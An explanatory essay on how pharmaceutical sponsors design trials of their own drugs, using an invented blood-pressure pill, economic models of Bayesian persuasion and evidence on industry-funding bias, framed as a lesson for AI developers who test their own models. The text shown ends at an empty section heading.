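# How drug companies design the trials of their own products, and what this implies for AI developers' safety tests

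## What is decided when a drug trial is designed, and who decides it?

A clinical trial is an experiment that measures what a treatment does to people. Before it begins, its sponsor, the company or body that starts and pays for the trial, usually writes a protocol. This document sets out which patients may enter, what they will receive, what the researchers will measure and how they will analyse the results. For a new drug, the sponsor is usually the company that hopes to sell it. Regulators, ethics committees and doctors can object to the sponsor's plan and sometimes stop it, but they rarely write it. Drug companies have designed trials of their own products for decades, and researchers have studied the consequences closely. AI developers are in a similar position when they design the tests of whether their own models are dangerous.

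### One drug, from first dose to sale

Suppose a company has a new pill for high blood pressure called exemplin. (The drug and its numbers are invented.) After laboratory and animal studies, the company wants to test it in people. In the United States, it files its plan with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can block the trial by placing it on "clinical hold". In the European Union, the member states give permission. They have authorised more than 10,600 trials since 2022, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). An ethics committee, which Americans call an institutional review board, must also approve the plan. It mainly considers the risk to participants and whether they know what they are agreeing to.

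Phase 1 usually involves a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, who take rising doses while staff watch for side effects. The sponsor chooses the starting dose and the size of each increase, and FDA or the ethics committee can object that they are too risky. Phase 2 involves perhaps a few hundred patients. The sponsor looks for a first sign that exemplin lowers blood pressure and picks the dose to use in later trials.

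Most pivotal trials, the ones the application for approval mainly relies on, are in phase 3. The sponsor decides the design, often with advice from a steering committee of academic doctors. The investigators, who are the doctors recruiting and treating patients at each hospital, can press for changes or decline to take part. The FDA can put a phase 2 or phase 3 trial on hold if its design is clearly inadequate to meet its stated objectives, but this power is limited because the sponsor sets those objectives.

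Once the company has the results, it applies for approval, and FDA decides whether the drug works and whether its benefits outweigh its risks. Payers, such as insurers and national health services, come last and decide separately whether to cover exemplin. RAPS's *Researchers find similar drug development to reimbursement timelines for major markets* describes an analysis which found that the time from first trial to that decision was similar in four major markets. By the time payers decide, the pivotal trials are over. A payer that wants to know how exemplin compares with a cheap older pill can refuse to pay or demand a discount, but it cannot change what the control group received. Any trials that follow approval belong to phase 4.

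### How much of this research industry funds

The share of trials that industry sponsors depends heavily on which trials one counts. *Characteristics of interventional clinical trials registered in ClinicalTrials.gov, 2018–2023*, which draws on the main US registry, found that industry sponsored 39.5% of the trials that started in 2018 and 35.8% of those that started in 2023. *Design, reporting, and research focus of neurology and psychiatry drug trials (2020–2023)* (Doneva, Sick and colleagues, 2026) found a steeper decline in those fields, from 45% in 2002 to 27% in 2023. Counting only drug trials raises the figure. In *Clinical trials in depression*, industry sponsored 19.1% of all the trials but 38.5% of those that tested a drug.

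The share of trials funded by industry is highest for newly approved drugs. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* reports that industry funded 44.6% of registered studies of drugs approved in 2016 and 80.4% of those of drugs approved in 2024, with a dip to 42.2% in 2020. So industry funds a minority of all trials but, in most recent years, a clear majority of the trials of newly approved drugs.

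### What the protocol fixes

*SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) lists 34 items that a protocol should cover, including why the control treatment was chosen and any authority the sponsor has over design, analysis and reporting. The protocol should describe these items clearly, but the paper does not prescribe how to design the trial. Exemplin's pivotal trial can illustrate the main items.

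*Eligibility criteria* are the rules on who may enter a trial. If 1,000 people attend a clinic with high blood pressure, and the protocol excludes 250 who are over 75 and another 150 with kidney disease, the trial can recruit from the remaining 600, and its result applies most directly to people like them. *Enrichment* means choosing patients so that an effect is more likely to show. A *run-in period* before the main trial can serve the same purpose. It can also change the side effects recorded. If all 600 take the drug for two weeks and the 60 who tolerate it badly leave, the trial will record fewer side effects than would occur in ordinary use.

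The *comparator* is what the control group receives, either a placebo or an existing treatment (an active comparator). Suppose blood pressure falls by 10 points on exemplin, 9 on the standard pill and 5 on placebo. It falls even on placebo because people often enrol when their readings are unusually high. Exemplin's benefit would be 5 points against placebo but 1 point against the standard pill.

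Each group in a trial is called an arm, and a *dose arm* takes one particular dose. If arms at 10, 20 and 40 milligrams showed falls of 8, 10 and 10 points, the sponsor would learn that the 40-milligram dose adds nothing over the 20-milligram dose. The sponsor could not learn this from a trial with only a 40-milligram arm.

*Randomisation* assigns patients to arms by chance. If 100 of 400 patients smoke and a computer splits the 400 evenly at random, then about 95 times in 100 the exemplin arm will contain between 42 and 58 smokers. Randomisation also tends to balance traits that nobody thought to measure. *Blinding* hides the allocation from patients, staff or both. Without it, nurses who expect exemplin to work might record blood pressures 2 points too low in that arm, and exemplin would appear to lower blood pressure by 2 points even if it were inert.

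The *endpoint* is the outcome on which the trial succeeds or fails. Exemplin's sponsor could count strokes, which are a *clinical endpoint*, one that concerns how patients feel, function or survive. It could instead measure blood pressure, a *surrogate endpoint* that stands in for such outcomes. Or it could use a *composite endpoint*, which counts a patient as soon as any one of several listed events occurs. If 20 patients have a stroke and 40 others have a heart attack, a composite of the two gives the sponsor 60 events to analyse instead of 20.

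The *significance level* is the chance of a positive result that a trial's designers will accept for a drug that does nothing. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance for companies, describes a one-sided level of 0.025 as common. At that level, about 25 of every 1,000 drugs that do nothing would pass a trial by chance.

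*Statistical power* is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. If patients' changes in blood pressure have a standard deviation of 15 points, a trial needs about 190 patients per arm to have 90% power to detect exemplin's 5-point benefit over placebo. With 50 per arm, its power drops to about 38%. Detecting the 1-point advantage over the standard pill with the same 90% power takes about 4,700 patients per arm. If the endpoint is stroke, and exemplin cuts the risk during the trial from 2% to 1.5%, the trial needs more than 14,000 per arm. Detecting rare harms can require even more patients. The choice of comparator and endpoint therefore largely determines what the trial costs.

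A sponsor that cannot afford a trial with 4,700 patients per arm, or does not expect its drug to prove better, can run a *noninferiority trial*, which aims to show that the drug is not worse than its comparator by more than a set amount, the *noninferiority margin*. Suppose the margin is 2 points, and exemplin lowers blood pressure by half a point less than the standard pill, with a 95% confidence interval running from 1.8 points less to 0.8 points more. Exemplin passes because 1.8 is within the 2-point margin. With a margin of 1 point, the same data would fail. The FDA warns that a pass can mean either that both drugs worked or that neither did, so the result depends on an assumption that the trial does not test, namely that the standard pill had its usual effect.

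### What the law requires and what regulators advise

Under US law a company must supply "substantial evidence" of a drug's effectiveness from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". FDA's regulations list the features of such an investigation: a suitable control, a sound method of selecting and assigning patients, measures against bias, a well-defined and reliable way to assess response, and an adequate analysis. They recognise five kinds of control, including placebo, an active treatment and a different dose of the same drug. Within these rules, the company has a wide choice of designs. What it must prove also depends on its own claim, because the evidence must show that the drug has the effect stated in the labelling the company proposes.

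Most of what FDA tells companies about good trial design is advice, and the agency defines "should" in its guidance as recommended but not required. In the 2026 draft, it prefers clinical endpoints "when feasible", wants eligibility criteria to reflect the patients who will use the drug, and asks sponsors to discuss their approach with it by the end-of-phase-2 meeting. A sponsor can also request a special protocol assessment, in which FDA reviews a planned pivotal trial and may agree in writing that its design could support approval.

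Companies take this advice seriously because FDA will later rule on their applications. But the pressure has limits. Prasad and Makary (2026) wrote *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* while serving as FDA's top regulator of biological products and its commissioner, respectively. They acknowledged that, although FDA reviews protocols, critics had faulted its approvals for letting manufacturers compare new drugs with control drugs that Americans no longer use.

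### One pivotal trial or two

In 1962 Congress gave FDA the power to demand "substantial evidence" that a drug works, which for decades the agency generally took to mean two adequate trials, according to STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*. Since 1997 the law has also let FDA accept one trial with confirmatory evidence, such as trial results in a related disease or for similar drugs. This exception became ordinary practice, and more than half of the 49 new medicines approved in 2020 had a single pivotal trial, according to BioPharma Dive.

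In February 2026 Prasad and Makary announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be FDA's default, and in June the agency issued draft guidance on the approach. Both men have since left their posts. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), reads the draft as leaving the statute unchanged but potentially making FDA justify any demand for a second trial. Under the draft, FDA generally expects either a highly persuasive trial or a source of strong confirmatory evidence, and its divisions may recommend a second trial where, for instance, the first leaves out part of the intended population. The comment period closed on 22 September. Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, a trade column of 3 December, still refers to the document as a draft and reports that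 EMA's leaders argued in September against making one trial a "rigid, default position".

Prasad and Makary themselves give the statistical case for requiring two trials, which is that an inert drug has 250 chances in 10,000 of passing one trial and about 6 in 10,000 of passing two. How much this matters depends on how many of the drugs that reach pivotal trials work. If 100 of 1,000 drugs work and every trial has 90% power, one trial each will pass 90 working drugs and about 22 inert ones, so a fifth of the successes are false. Requiring two successes passes 81 working drugs and, on average, fewer than one inert drug. If 500 of the 1,000 work, less than 3% of the successes are false even with one trial each. Prasad and Makary in effect argue that modern biology has moved drug development towards the second of these cases. In its draft, FDA allows for the first by saying that a single trial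 at the usual significance level may not be enough where the prior chance of success is low.

### A sound trial of a convenient question

A positive result opens the way to approval for exemplin. If a million patients then take the pill at $400 a year, annual sales reach $400 million. Prasad and Makary put the cost of a single pivotal study at $30 million to $150 million. If the result is negative, the company can lose both that money and the drug, so it has a strong reason to prefer a design that is likely to succeed.

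The sponsor can act on that preference without cheating. A *biased trial* gives a wrong answer to its question, for example because many patients drop out, or because staff guess who is on the drug and score them generously. A trial of a *convenient question* gives a correct answer, but the sponsor chose the question because the answer was likely to be favorable, and doctors and patients may need a different one answered. Exemplin's maker could run a perfectly blinded trial against placebo, in patients under 75, with blood pressure at twelve weeks as the endpoint. The 5-point benefit would be real, but a doctor deciding whether to switch an 80-year-old from the standard pill to exemplin, in the hope of preventing a stroke, would learn almost nothing from the trial.

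Repeating a biased trial properly should give a different answer, but repeating the convenient trial will give the same answer every time. Prasad and Makary use this point to defend the one-trial default, arguing that even four studies can mislead if they have a substandard control arm or a dubious endpoint. It is equally a reason to value a second trial of a different design. FDA notes in its draft that two nonidentical trials may be more persuasive than two identical ones, because an unrecognised flaw is less likely to affect both.

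Published trials are consistent with this pattern of sound conduct and questions that favour the sponsor's product. In *Comparing the Clinical Trial Characteristics of Industry-Funded Trials and Non Industry-Funded Trials*, Hughes, Van Bakel and colleagues (2024) compared 697 trials with industry funding and 835 without it, all published in three leading medical journals between 2015 and 2019.

| | Industry-funded | Not industry-funded |
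|---|---|---|
| Double-blind | 47% | 25% |
| Placebo as comparator | 45% | 23% |
| Surrogate endpoint | 48% | 36% |
| Positive main result | 82% | 54% |

The first row counts in industry's favour. The next two are what one would expect if sponsors chose easier questions, but they could also have innocent explanations. A company can make a matching placebo more easily than a university can, and 81% of the industry-funded trials tested drugs, compared with 50% of the others. Hughes and colleagues point out that the last row may reflect companies spending their money on products that already looked promising in earlier phases, or leaving their failures unpublished. Published trials alone cannot show how much each explanation contributes.

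## Which trial would a company choose if it wanted approval?

To tell whether a trial's design is strategic or has an innocent explanation, it helps to know what a strategic sponsor would do. Economists have worked out what a sponsor would do if it wanted approval whether or not its drug worked, and the regulator wanted to approve only drugs that did. Such a sponsor can do well even if it fully discloses the trial's design and result.

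### Persuasion without deception

Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow set out the basic model, *Bayesian persuasion*, in 2011. One party picks a test and commits to revealing the result. The other sees the test and its result, revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and then does what it thinks best. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 drugs like exemplin, the invented blood pressure pill, work. The company and the regulator then both start out believing that exemplin has a 0.3 probability of working. The regulator approves any drug with a probability of at least 0.5, so it would reject exemplin without a trial.

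With a perfect test, the 300 working drugs pass, the other 700 fail, and the company's chance of approval is 30%. The company can double that chance with a worse test, one that passes every working drug but also three in seven of the inert ones. Then 300 working and 300 inert drugs pass, so a drug that passes has an even chance of working. That just meets the regulator's standard (in the model, the regulator approves in a tie), so the company's chance of approval rises to 60%.

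No other trial would win approval more than 60% of the time. A trial can raise or lower the regulator's belief, but the average belief over all possible results has to stay at 0.3. Otherwise the regulator could predict how its belief would shift, and should have shifted it already. The regulator approves only when its belief is at least 0.5, so if the company won approval more than 60% of the time, the average would exceed 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

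The regulator understands all this and reasons correctly, but it gains nothing from the trial. Its threshold of 0.5 means that it considers approving an inert drug as bad as approving a working one is good. The harm from approving 300 inert drugs therefore cancels the benefit from approving 300 working ones, and by its own standards the regulator does no better than if it had rejected every drug untested.

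The company's test never fails a working drug, because that would lose an approval and gain nothing. It passes as many inert drugs as the regulator will tolerate, and a stricter regulator tolerates fewer. At a threshold of 0.9, the company can pass only 1 in 21 inert drugs, and its chance of approval drops to 33%, barely more than a perfect test would give it. So a higher standard of proof can make a self-interested company choose a much more informative trial.

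Regulators also limit false positives directly, through the significance level. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) describes late-stage drug trials as designed by the sponsor but judged by the regulator, using a statistical test that the regulator fixes beforehand and that need not suit the sponsor. A one-sided level of 0.025 rules out the three-in-seven test but leaves the company free to choose the trial's power. If 30% of drugs work, the chance of approval is about 29% with 90% power but only 13% with 38% power, which is the power exemplin's trial would have with 50 patients per arm.

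The significance level does not prevent the company from choosing a convenient comparison either. A trial with 190 patients per arm is large enough to test exemplin against placebo, but it would give the drug only about a 10% chance of beating the standard pill.

This analysis depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that the regulator can see the trial's design for free. Felgenhauer (2017), in *Endogenous Persuasion with Costly Verification*, found that communication breaks down if checking the design costs something, every result is public and the sender can design any test. This is probably because a regulator that gains nothing from a trial, as with the three-in-seven test, has no reason to pay for an inspection. A company that expects no inspection would switch to a test that every drug passes, and a regulator that foresees this would ignore the result.

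The other assumption is that the company commits to its test in advance. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019) varied the sender's power to commit in a laboratory experiment and found general support for the theory. When senders could not lie about what they knew, more commitment made their messages less informative, as the theory predicts. A sender that already holds verifiable facts looks suspicious if it stays silent, but one that commits early can arrange not to produce the awkward facts. Preregistering a trial therefore stops a company from changing its test afterwards, but not from choosing a convenient test at the start.

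### Who has to prove what

So far we have assumed that the drug stays off the market until the company persuades the regulator to approve it. When the question is whether a drug causes harm, the drug is often already on sale and stays there unless the regulator withdraws it. Suppose exemplin is on sale, there is a 20% chance that it causes heart attacks, and the regulator will withdraw it if that probability reaches 50%. Without another trial, exemplin stays on sale. A trial can change the regulator's decision only by getting the drug withdrawn, so the company does best to run no trial. If it has to run one, it does best to choose a trial with little power to detect harm.

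Now suppose the regulator requires the company to rule out the harm in a noninferiority trial, with a margin for extra heart attacks. Without a trial, exemplin comes off the market. The trial's power is the probability that a harmless drug passes, so the company wants as much power as it can afford. The table shows the chance that exemplin stays on sale if each trial has a significance level of 2.5%, which is the chance of a false alarm in the first row and of passing a harmful drug in the second.

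| | No trial | 20% power | 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug stays unless a trial shows harm | 100% | 94% | 80% |
| Drug goes unless a trial rules harm out | 0% | 16.5% | 72.5% |

The drug and the doubts about it are the same in both rows. Only the burden of proof differs, and that reverses whether a large trial is in the company's interest.

*Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) presents a model with the same logic. If the evaluator would accept a treatment without evidence, an honest experiment improves the evaluator's decisions but hurts the researcher, because a bad result can lead the evaluator to reject the treatment. If the evaluator would otherwise reject it, both benefit from the experiment.

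The argument applies most strongly to a company with doubts about its own drug. A company certain that exemplin is harmless would face the same 2.5% risk of a false alarm whatever the trial's power, so its only reason to prefer a weak trial would be the lower cost. Companies may also want good safety data because they fear lawsuits, need doctors' trust or do not want to hurt anyone. How much these motives matter is an empirical question. When the FDA began to require heart safety trials of diabetes drugs, it moved the burden of proof in roughly the way the table describes.

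### Predictions that evidence can test

If sponsors design trials to win approval and keep it, several things should follow:

- Trials should have ample power for efficacy, because a false negative costs the sponsor an approval.
- Trials should have little power for harm wherever a drug stays on sale unless someone shows harm. Power should rise when the company has to rule harm out.
- Sponsors should pick comparators, doses, endpoints and patients that favour their product, within the limits that regulators enforce.
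- These patterns should weaken when someone with no stake in approval designs the trial.

A sponsor cannot set a trial's power to detect efficacy and its power to detect harm entirely separately, because both depend on the same patients. But it can choose an endpoint that needs only a few hundred patients to show efficacy. If exemplin causes a dangerous reaction in 1 of every 1,000 people who take it, a trial that gives it to 190 people has about a 17% chance of including at least one case.

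Cost is the hardest rival explanation to rule out, because it would lead companies to many of the same choices. *Designing persuasive experiments* (Adusumilli and Vemulapati, 2026) uses a median cost of $41,000 per participant. At that price, exemplin's blood pressure trial against placebo costs about $16 million, and the trial that counts strokes costs more than $1.1 billion. A company that cared only about patients' health might still begin with the blood pressure trial. Small trials and surrogate endpoints are therefore weak evidence that a company is being strategic. Giving the comparator drug at too low a dose is better evidence, because it makes the sponsor's drug look better without reducing the cost of answering the doctor's question.

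Selective publication can also fill journals with positive trials, even if nobody designed the trials to favor a product. But it doesn't change the trials' protocols, so researchers can distinguish the two explanations by checking the predictions about power, comparators and endpoints in registered trials that were never published.

### When the company cannot build any test it likes

A company cannot commission a trial that passes exactly three in seven inert drugs. In *Experimental Persuasion*, Ball and Espin-Sanchez (2021) therefore let the sender choose only from a given set of feasible experiments. Bayesian persuasion is the special case in which every experiment is feasible. They also allow for experiments that cost money and for receivers who do not reason by Bayes' rule.

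An invented example shows how much the restriction matters. Suppose exemplin's maker can choose between only two trials, and the regulator again starts with a 0.3 probability that the drug works and approves it at 0.5. In the large trial, 95% of working drugs and 5% of inert ones pass, so the chance of approval is 32%. In the small trial, 70% of working drugs and 25% of inert ones pass. A pass still raises the regulator's probability to 0.55, which is enough for approval, so the chance of approval is 38.5%. The company picks the small trial even if both are free.

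Ball and Espin-Sanchez also consider a sender that can commit to garbling, which means adding noise to the outcome. If exemplin's maker could run the large trial and then turn about 38% of the failures into passes by lottery, its chance of approval would rise to 58%, close to the theoretical ceiling. No regulator would accept a lottery in a protocol, so the company has to look for an ordinary trial whose errors happen to suit it. The available trials therefore limit how far the company can persuade the regulator.

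Sample size is one thing a sponsor can actually choose. In *Optimal sample sizes and statistical decision rules*, Patil and Salant (2024) study a designer who chooses how many yes-or-no observations a decision maker receives. The decision maker uses them to estimate the success rate and accepts if the estimate reaches a threshold, t. Unlike in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, a better product always makes good results more likely, as one would expect in a clinical trial.

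A pessimistic designer, who thinks low success rates are more likely than high ones, should choose the largest whole number of observations that does not exceed 1/t. If the threshold t is 0.4, 1/t is 2.5, so the designer offers two observations. One success out of two gives an estimate of 50%, so the decision maker accepts unless both fail. If the true success rate is only 20%, the chance of acceptance is 36%. A third observation would lower that chance to about 10%, because one success in three is below the threshold. The chance is 12% with ten observations and almost zero with a hundred.

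The result still holds if observations cost money, though a high enough cost makes the sample even smaller. But it depends on the designer's pessimism. At a threshold of 0.6, a pessimistic designer offers one observation, while a designer whose prior leans towards high success rates (in a way that Patil and Salant define precisely) offers five, of which three must succeed. A designer who is sure that the true rate is above the threshold wants to supply unlimited data. A company that has to rule out harm and believes its drug is safe is in the same position, since a small trial is much riskier for it than a large one.

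Patil and Salant's decision maker, however, looks only at whether the estimate clears the threshold and ignores how uncertain it is. A significance test guards against this. Two successes out of two would occur 16% of the time even if the true rate were 40%, so the result would not be significant at the usual level. A sponsor therefore cannot gain from a tiny trial when testing efficacy, where FDA applies such tests, but the danger is much greater for side effects, where a reader may simply compare a handful of cases in each arm.

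### What if the regulator cannot see the selection?

In these models the regulator sees the whole design. In Di Tillio and colleagues' model, the researcher acts on private information, and the evaluator cannot see what the researcher chose but knows the researcher had the choice. Whether this hurts the evaluator depends on what the researcher manipulates and how demanding the evaluator is.

Their example has two sites, Milan and Copenhagen. At each site, the treatment is equally likely to raise a patient's health by one point or do nothing. Each patient's health without treatment is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The evaluator sees the health of one treated patient, and accepts if the expected effect, averaged over the two sites, is at least as large as the cost of acceptance. If nobody manipulates the trial, a treated patient's health of 0, 1 or 2 implies an expected effect of 1/4, 1/2 or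 3/4, respectively.

*Selective sampling* means choosing where to run the experiment. The researcher privately learns the effect at one site, uses that site if the treatment works there, and otherwise tries the other. A top score now implies an expected effect of only 2/3, since the evaluator knows the researcher may have picked the site because the treatment works there. But a score of 0 is much worse news than before, because it means the treatment failed at both sites. An evaluator inclined to accept the treatment gains from selective sampling, because bad news is now more informative, while a demanding evaluator loses.

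*Selective assignment* means giving the treatment to the patient who would have been healthier anyway. This can help a demanding evaluator because it removes some of the noise. Treated patients nearly always start at 1, so they usually score 2 if the treatment works and cannot score 2 if it doesn't. *Selective reporting* means running the experiment at both sites and disclosing the better score. Its effects are less consistent. The table shows how a rational evaluator fares in each case, compared with an honest experiment.

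| Manipulation | Evaluator gains if the cost of acceptance is | Evaluator loses if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Selective sampling | below 1/2 | between 1/2 and 3/4 |
| Selective assignment, no control group | between 5/12 and 3/4 | between 1/4 and 5/12 |
| Selective reporting | below 1/3, or between 2/5 and 2/3 | between 1/3 and 2/5, or between 2/3 and 3/4 |

Manipulation can also hurt the researcher. If the cost of acceptance lies between 2/3 and 3/4, the evaluator would accept after an honest top score, but not after a top score from a site that the researcher may have picked. Both sides would be better off if the researcher could prove that it had not peeked. Di Tillio and colleagues call this a credibility crisis. They also find that a control group is worth more when the researcher may be manipulating assignment. In this example, the control group removes the evaluator's entire loss.

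These results assume one or two patients and all-or-nothing effects, so the exact boundaries mean little for real trials. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) treats the problem more generally. According to a 2018 draft of that paper, selection that the evaluator anticipates makes an experiment more accurate if the noise in the data follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, but can make it less accurate for some other distributions. This is better news for regulators than one would expect, but it depends on their anticipating the selection.

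*Persuasion Bias in Science* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2019), an experiment that shares its main title with the earlier theory paper, tested whether people do anticipate it. At a laboratory in Montreal, 18 people played researchers and 18 played evaluators, while another 18 evaluators faced a robot researcher. Each of two bins held 50 balls, all red or all blue with equal chance, and each red ball was worth one point. The researcher chose which bin to reveal. In half the rounds, the researcher first privately learned the colour of the balls in one bin. The evaluator then chose between the points in both bins and a sure payment of 10, 40 or 70 points, which represented the cost of acceptance.

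The researchers manipulated much as the theory predicts, following the best strategy 83.9% of the time. The evaluators did not adjust enough. A red bin meant that the two bins were worth about 67 points on average when the researcher had inside information, compared with 75 when the researcher had none. An evaluator who could get a sure 70 points by rejecting should therefore have switched from always accepting to never accepting. The evaluators who faced human researchers accepted 51% of the time without manipulation and 46% with it.

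Because of this, the researchers mostly avoided the losses that theory predicts. Degan and colleagues calculated expected payoffs from the players' choices. Manipulation raised the researchers' payoff from 59 to 65 points when the evaluator's sure payment was 40, and from 29 to 34 when it was 70, where theory predicts a loss. It made no real difference when the payment was 10. Evaluators gained slightly when the payment was 10 (from 46 to 48 points) or 40 (from 54 to 57), and lost slightly when it was 70 (from 70 to 68), as predicted.

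Practice may explain part of the evaluators' improvement, because every session began with the honest rounds. Among evaluators who faced human researchers, only the gain at the middle cost was statistically clear. The FDA's statisticians are also more expert than the players in Montreal. Still, the experiment suggests that scepticism alone may not make manipulation unprofitable.

### A minimum benefit in place of a fixed threshold

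Adusumilli and Vemulapati, two economists at the University of Pennsylvania, propose that a regulator instead set a minimum for the expected benefit to society from the trial and the decision that follows, and let the company run any design that meets it. Without this minimum, their model becomes Bayesian persuasion with costly experiments.

In an *adaptive trial*, the sponsor looks at the data as they come in and can stop early. The FDA has encouraged such trials for years, and in 2026 it issued draft guidance encouraging Bayesian statistics in trial design. Together, adaptive trials and Bayesian statistics give sponsors more room to persuade the regulator. If the design were unrestricted, a company would stop as soon as the estimated effect was barely above zero, because a regulator that approves whatever looks better on balance would approve at that point.

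Under the minimum-benefit rule, the company and the regulator agree on how to divide patients between the arms. Both want the most precise answer for the money, so both would put more patients in the arm where outcomes vary more. They disagree about when to stop the trial, but only because approval brings the company some profit that does not depend on how well the drug works. That profit makes the company willing to stop and declare success on weaker evidence than it would require to stop and declare failure.

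The regulator needs a shared starting belief about the drug's effect, but it does not need to know the company's costs or profits, which the company would have reason to misstate. Adusumilli and Vemulapati would estimate that belief from phase 2 results or earlier trials of similar drugs. They suggest setting the minimum at the benefit society would expect from a conventional randomised trial.

They then estimated the proposal's effects for a typical phase 3 trial of 300 patients, using a prior based on the Cochrane database of medical reviews. The company's preferred design had the same expected benefit as the conventional trial but needed about 48% fewer patients on average, saving nearly $6 million. About 86% of simulated trials stopped before the 300th patient. If the regulator instead raised the minimum until the average trial was back at 300 patients, the expected benefit rose by only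 3.2%, so by this estimate better design would mainly save companies money.

Some of the inputs are rough. Nobody observes the profit from approval that is unrelated to a drug's effect, so Adusumilli and Vemulapati divide an estimate of a drug's total value, $802 million, by the square root of 300 to get $46.3 million. They report that halving or doubling this figure hardly changes the stopping rule. A larger problem is that their measure of benefit depends only on one difference between two treatments. A trial that stops after an average of about 156 patients may show whether exemplin lowers blood pressure, but it is even less likely than a trial of 300 to reveal a rare harm. Unless the regulator also valued learning about harms, a company could meet the minimum and still choose the trial least likely to find one.

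## Do company-funded trials favour the company's drug?

On average, company-funded trials favour the company's product more often than other trials do, as we would expect if companies design trials to win approval. The standard source is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, an international organisation that assesses medical evidence. The review covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. The company-sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies had favourable results and half had favourable conclusions, these ratios would mean favourable results in about 64% of company-sponsored studies and favourable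 conclusions in 67%.

There is much less evidence on harms. Only four papers compared them, and the resulting ratio of 1.37 has a confidence interval from 0.64 to 2.93, so the review does not establish whether companies' studies make their products look safer.

The reviewers found that company-sponsored studies did no worse than others on standard risk-of-bias ratings, which cover matters such as how a trial randomises patients, how many drop out and whether it leaves out unfavourable outcomes. Company-sponsored studies were also 1.25 times as likely to have satisfactory blinding. Lundh and colleagues concluded that there is an industry bias that the standard ratings do not detect. This is what one would expect if companies ran sound trials of questions that suited them, since the ratings do not cover the choice of question.

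*Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?* (Roig-Loscertales, 2026) starts from Cochrane's own definition of bias and argues that researchers should abandon the notion of funding bias. But the gap in results still needs an explanation, whatever one calls it.

An earlier review, *Pharmaceutical Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome and Quality* (Lexchin, Bero and colleagues, 2003), reports a much higher figure of 4.05, but this is an odds ratio, while the Cochrane figures are risk ratios. The two measures can differ widely for the same data. In one of the studies the review pooled, 181 of 209 industry-funded trials (87%) had positive outcomes, compared with 62 of 96 others (65%), which gives a risk ratio of 1.34. The odds ratio is about 3.5, because the industry-funded trials had about 6.5 successes for every failure and the others about 1.8.

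The 2003 figure also mixes different kinds of research. Seven of its 18 comparisons came from studies of whether drugs were worth their cost, and the other 11 from clinical trials or meta-analyses. The reviewers found only 13 of their 30 studies through database searches. They took the rest from their own files, outside experts and reference lists, which may favour well-known, striking results. Still, none of the 13 studies that compared methods reported that industry-funded research was worse, which agrees with the later Cochrane finding on quality.

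### Comparing like with like

Company-funded trials could succeed more often than others even if the funder had no influence on the results. Suppose that 80% of painkiller trials and 20% of dementia trials succeed, whoever pays. If companies run 80 painkiller trials and 20 dementia trials, and universities run 20 painkiller trials and 80 dementia trials, companies will have 68 successes and universities 32. Companies would succeed more than twice as often only because they ran more painkiller trials. Many of the papers in the Cochrane review could be confounded in this way.

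*Meta-epidemiological studies* reduce the problem. A meta-analysis combines trials of a similar question, such as whether one type of drug prevents relapse in one disease. A meta-epidemiological study compares trials that have some feature with trials that lack it, within each of many meta-analyses. For commercial funding, the usual measure is a *ratio of odds ratios*. Each trial's odds ratio is the odds of a bad outcome on the treatment divided by the odds in the control group, so a lower number means a bigger benefit. The ratio of odds ratios is the odds ratio in commercially funded trials divided by the odds ratio in other trials, so it is below 1 if the commercially funded trials show bigger benefits.

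On this measure the gap nearly disappears. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) pooled eight meta-epidemiological studies covering 2,725 trials in 264 meta-analyses. The overall ratio was 0.95 (interval 0.85 to 1.06), so the data are compatible with moderate exaggeration or none.

However, the eight studies did not all measure the same thing. Those that recorded only whether a company had paid for the trial had a combined ratio of 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17). Those that assessed the risk that the funder had influenced the trial had a combined ratio of 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97). Control over a trial may therefore matter more than payment for it. Nejstgaard and colleagues had planned this comparison in advance, which makes it more credible. They still call for confirmation, and the comparison divides only eight studies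 into two groups.

A larger project, Commercial Funding in Trials (COMFIT), should give a firmer answer. *Combining meta-epidemiological study datasets on commercial funding of randomised clinical trials*, by Nejstgaard, Lundh and colleagues, describes how they persuaded other researchers to share their data. Seven of the 17 contributing studies had recorded who funded each trial but had never published an analysis of funding. Including them guards against selection bias, since researchers may be more likely to publish such an analysis if it finds an effect.

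After removing overlapping and uninformative data, Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues had 4,936 trials from 554 meta-analyses. Their paper, *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, reports a preliminary ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), but this comes only from the largest contributing study, which supplied 19% of the trials, and is not the project's main analysis. In addition, 35% of the trials in the database did not report who funded them. The *Annual Report 2025* of Cochrane Denmark & CEBMO, the Danish research centre that leads the project, gives 2026 as the expected year for the main publication, but no final results had appeared by early December.

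Comparing trials within a meta-analysis can also miss strategic design. Suppose the maker of exemplin, the invented blood pressure pill, tests it against placebo and finds a 5-point benefit, while a university tests it against the standard pill and finds a 1-point benefit. These trials would normally go into different meta-analyses, so nobody would compare them. The ratio of odds ratios could be exactly 1 even though the company had picked the question with the more flattering answer. A ratio near 1 is therefore evidence that companies do not greatly exaggerate the answer to a given question, but it provides little evidence about how they choose the question.

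### How a small exaggeration produces many more positive trials

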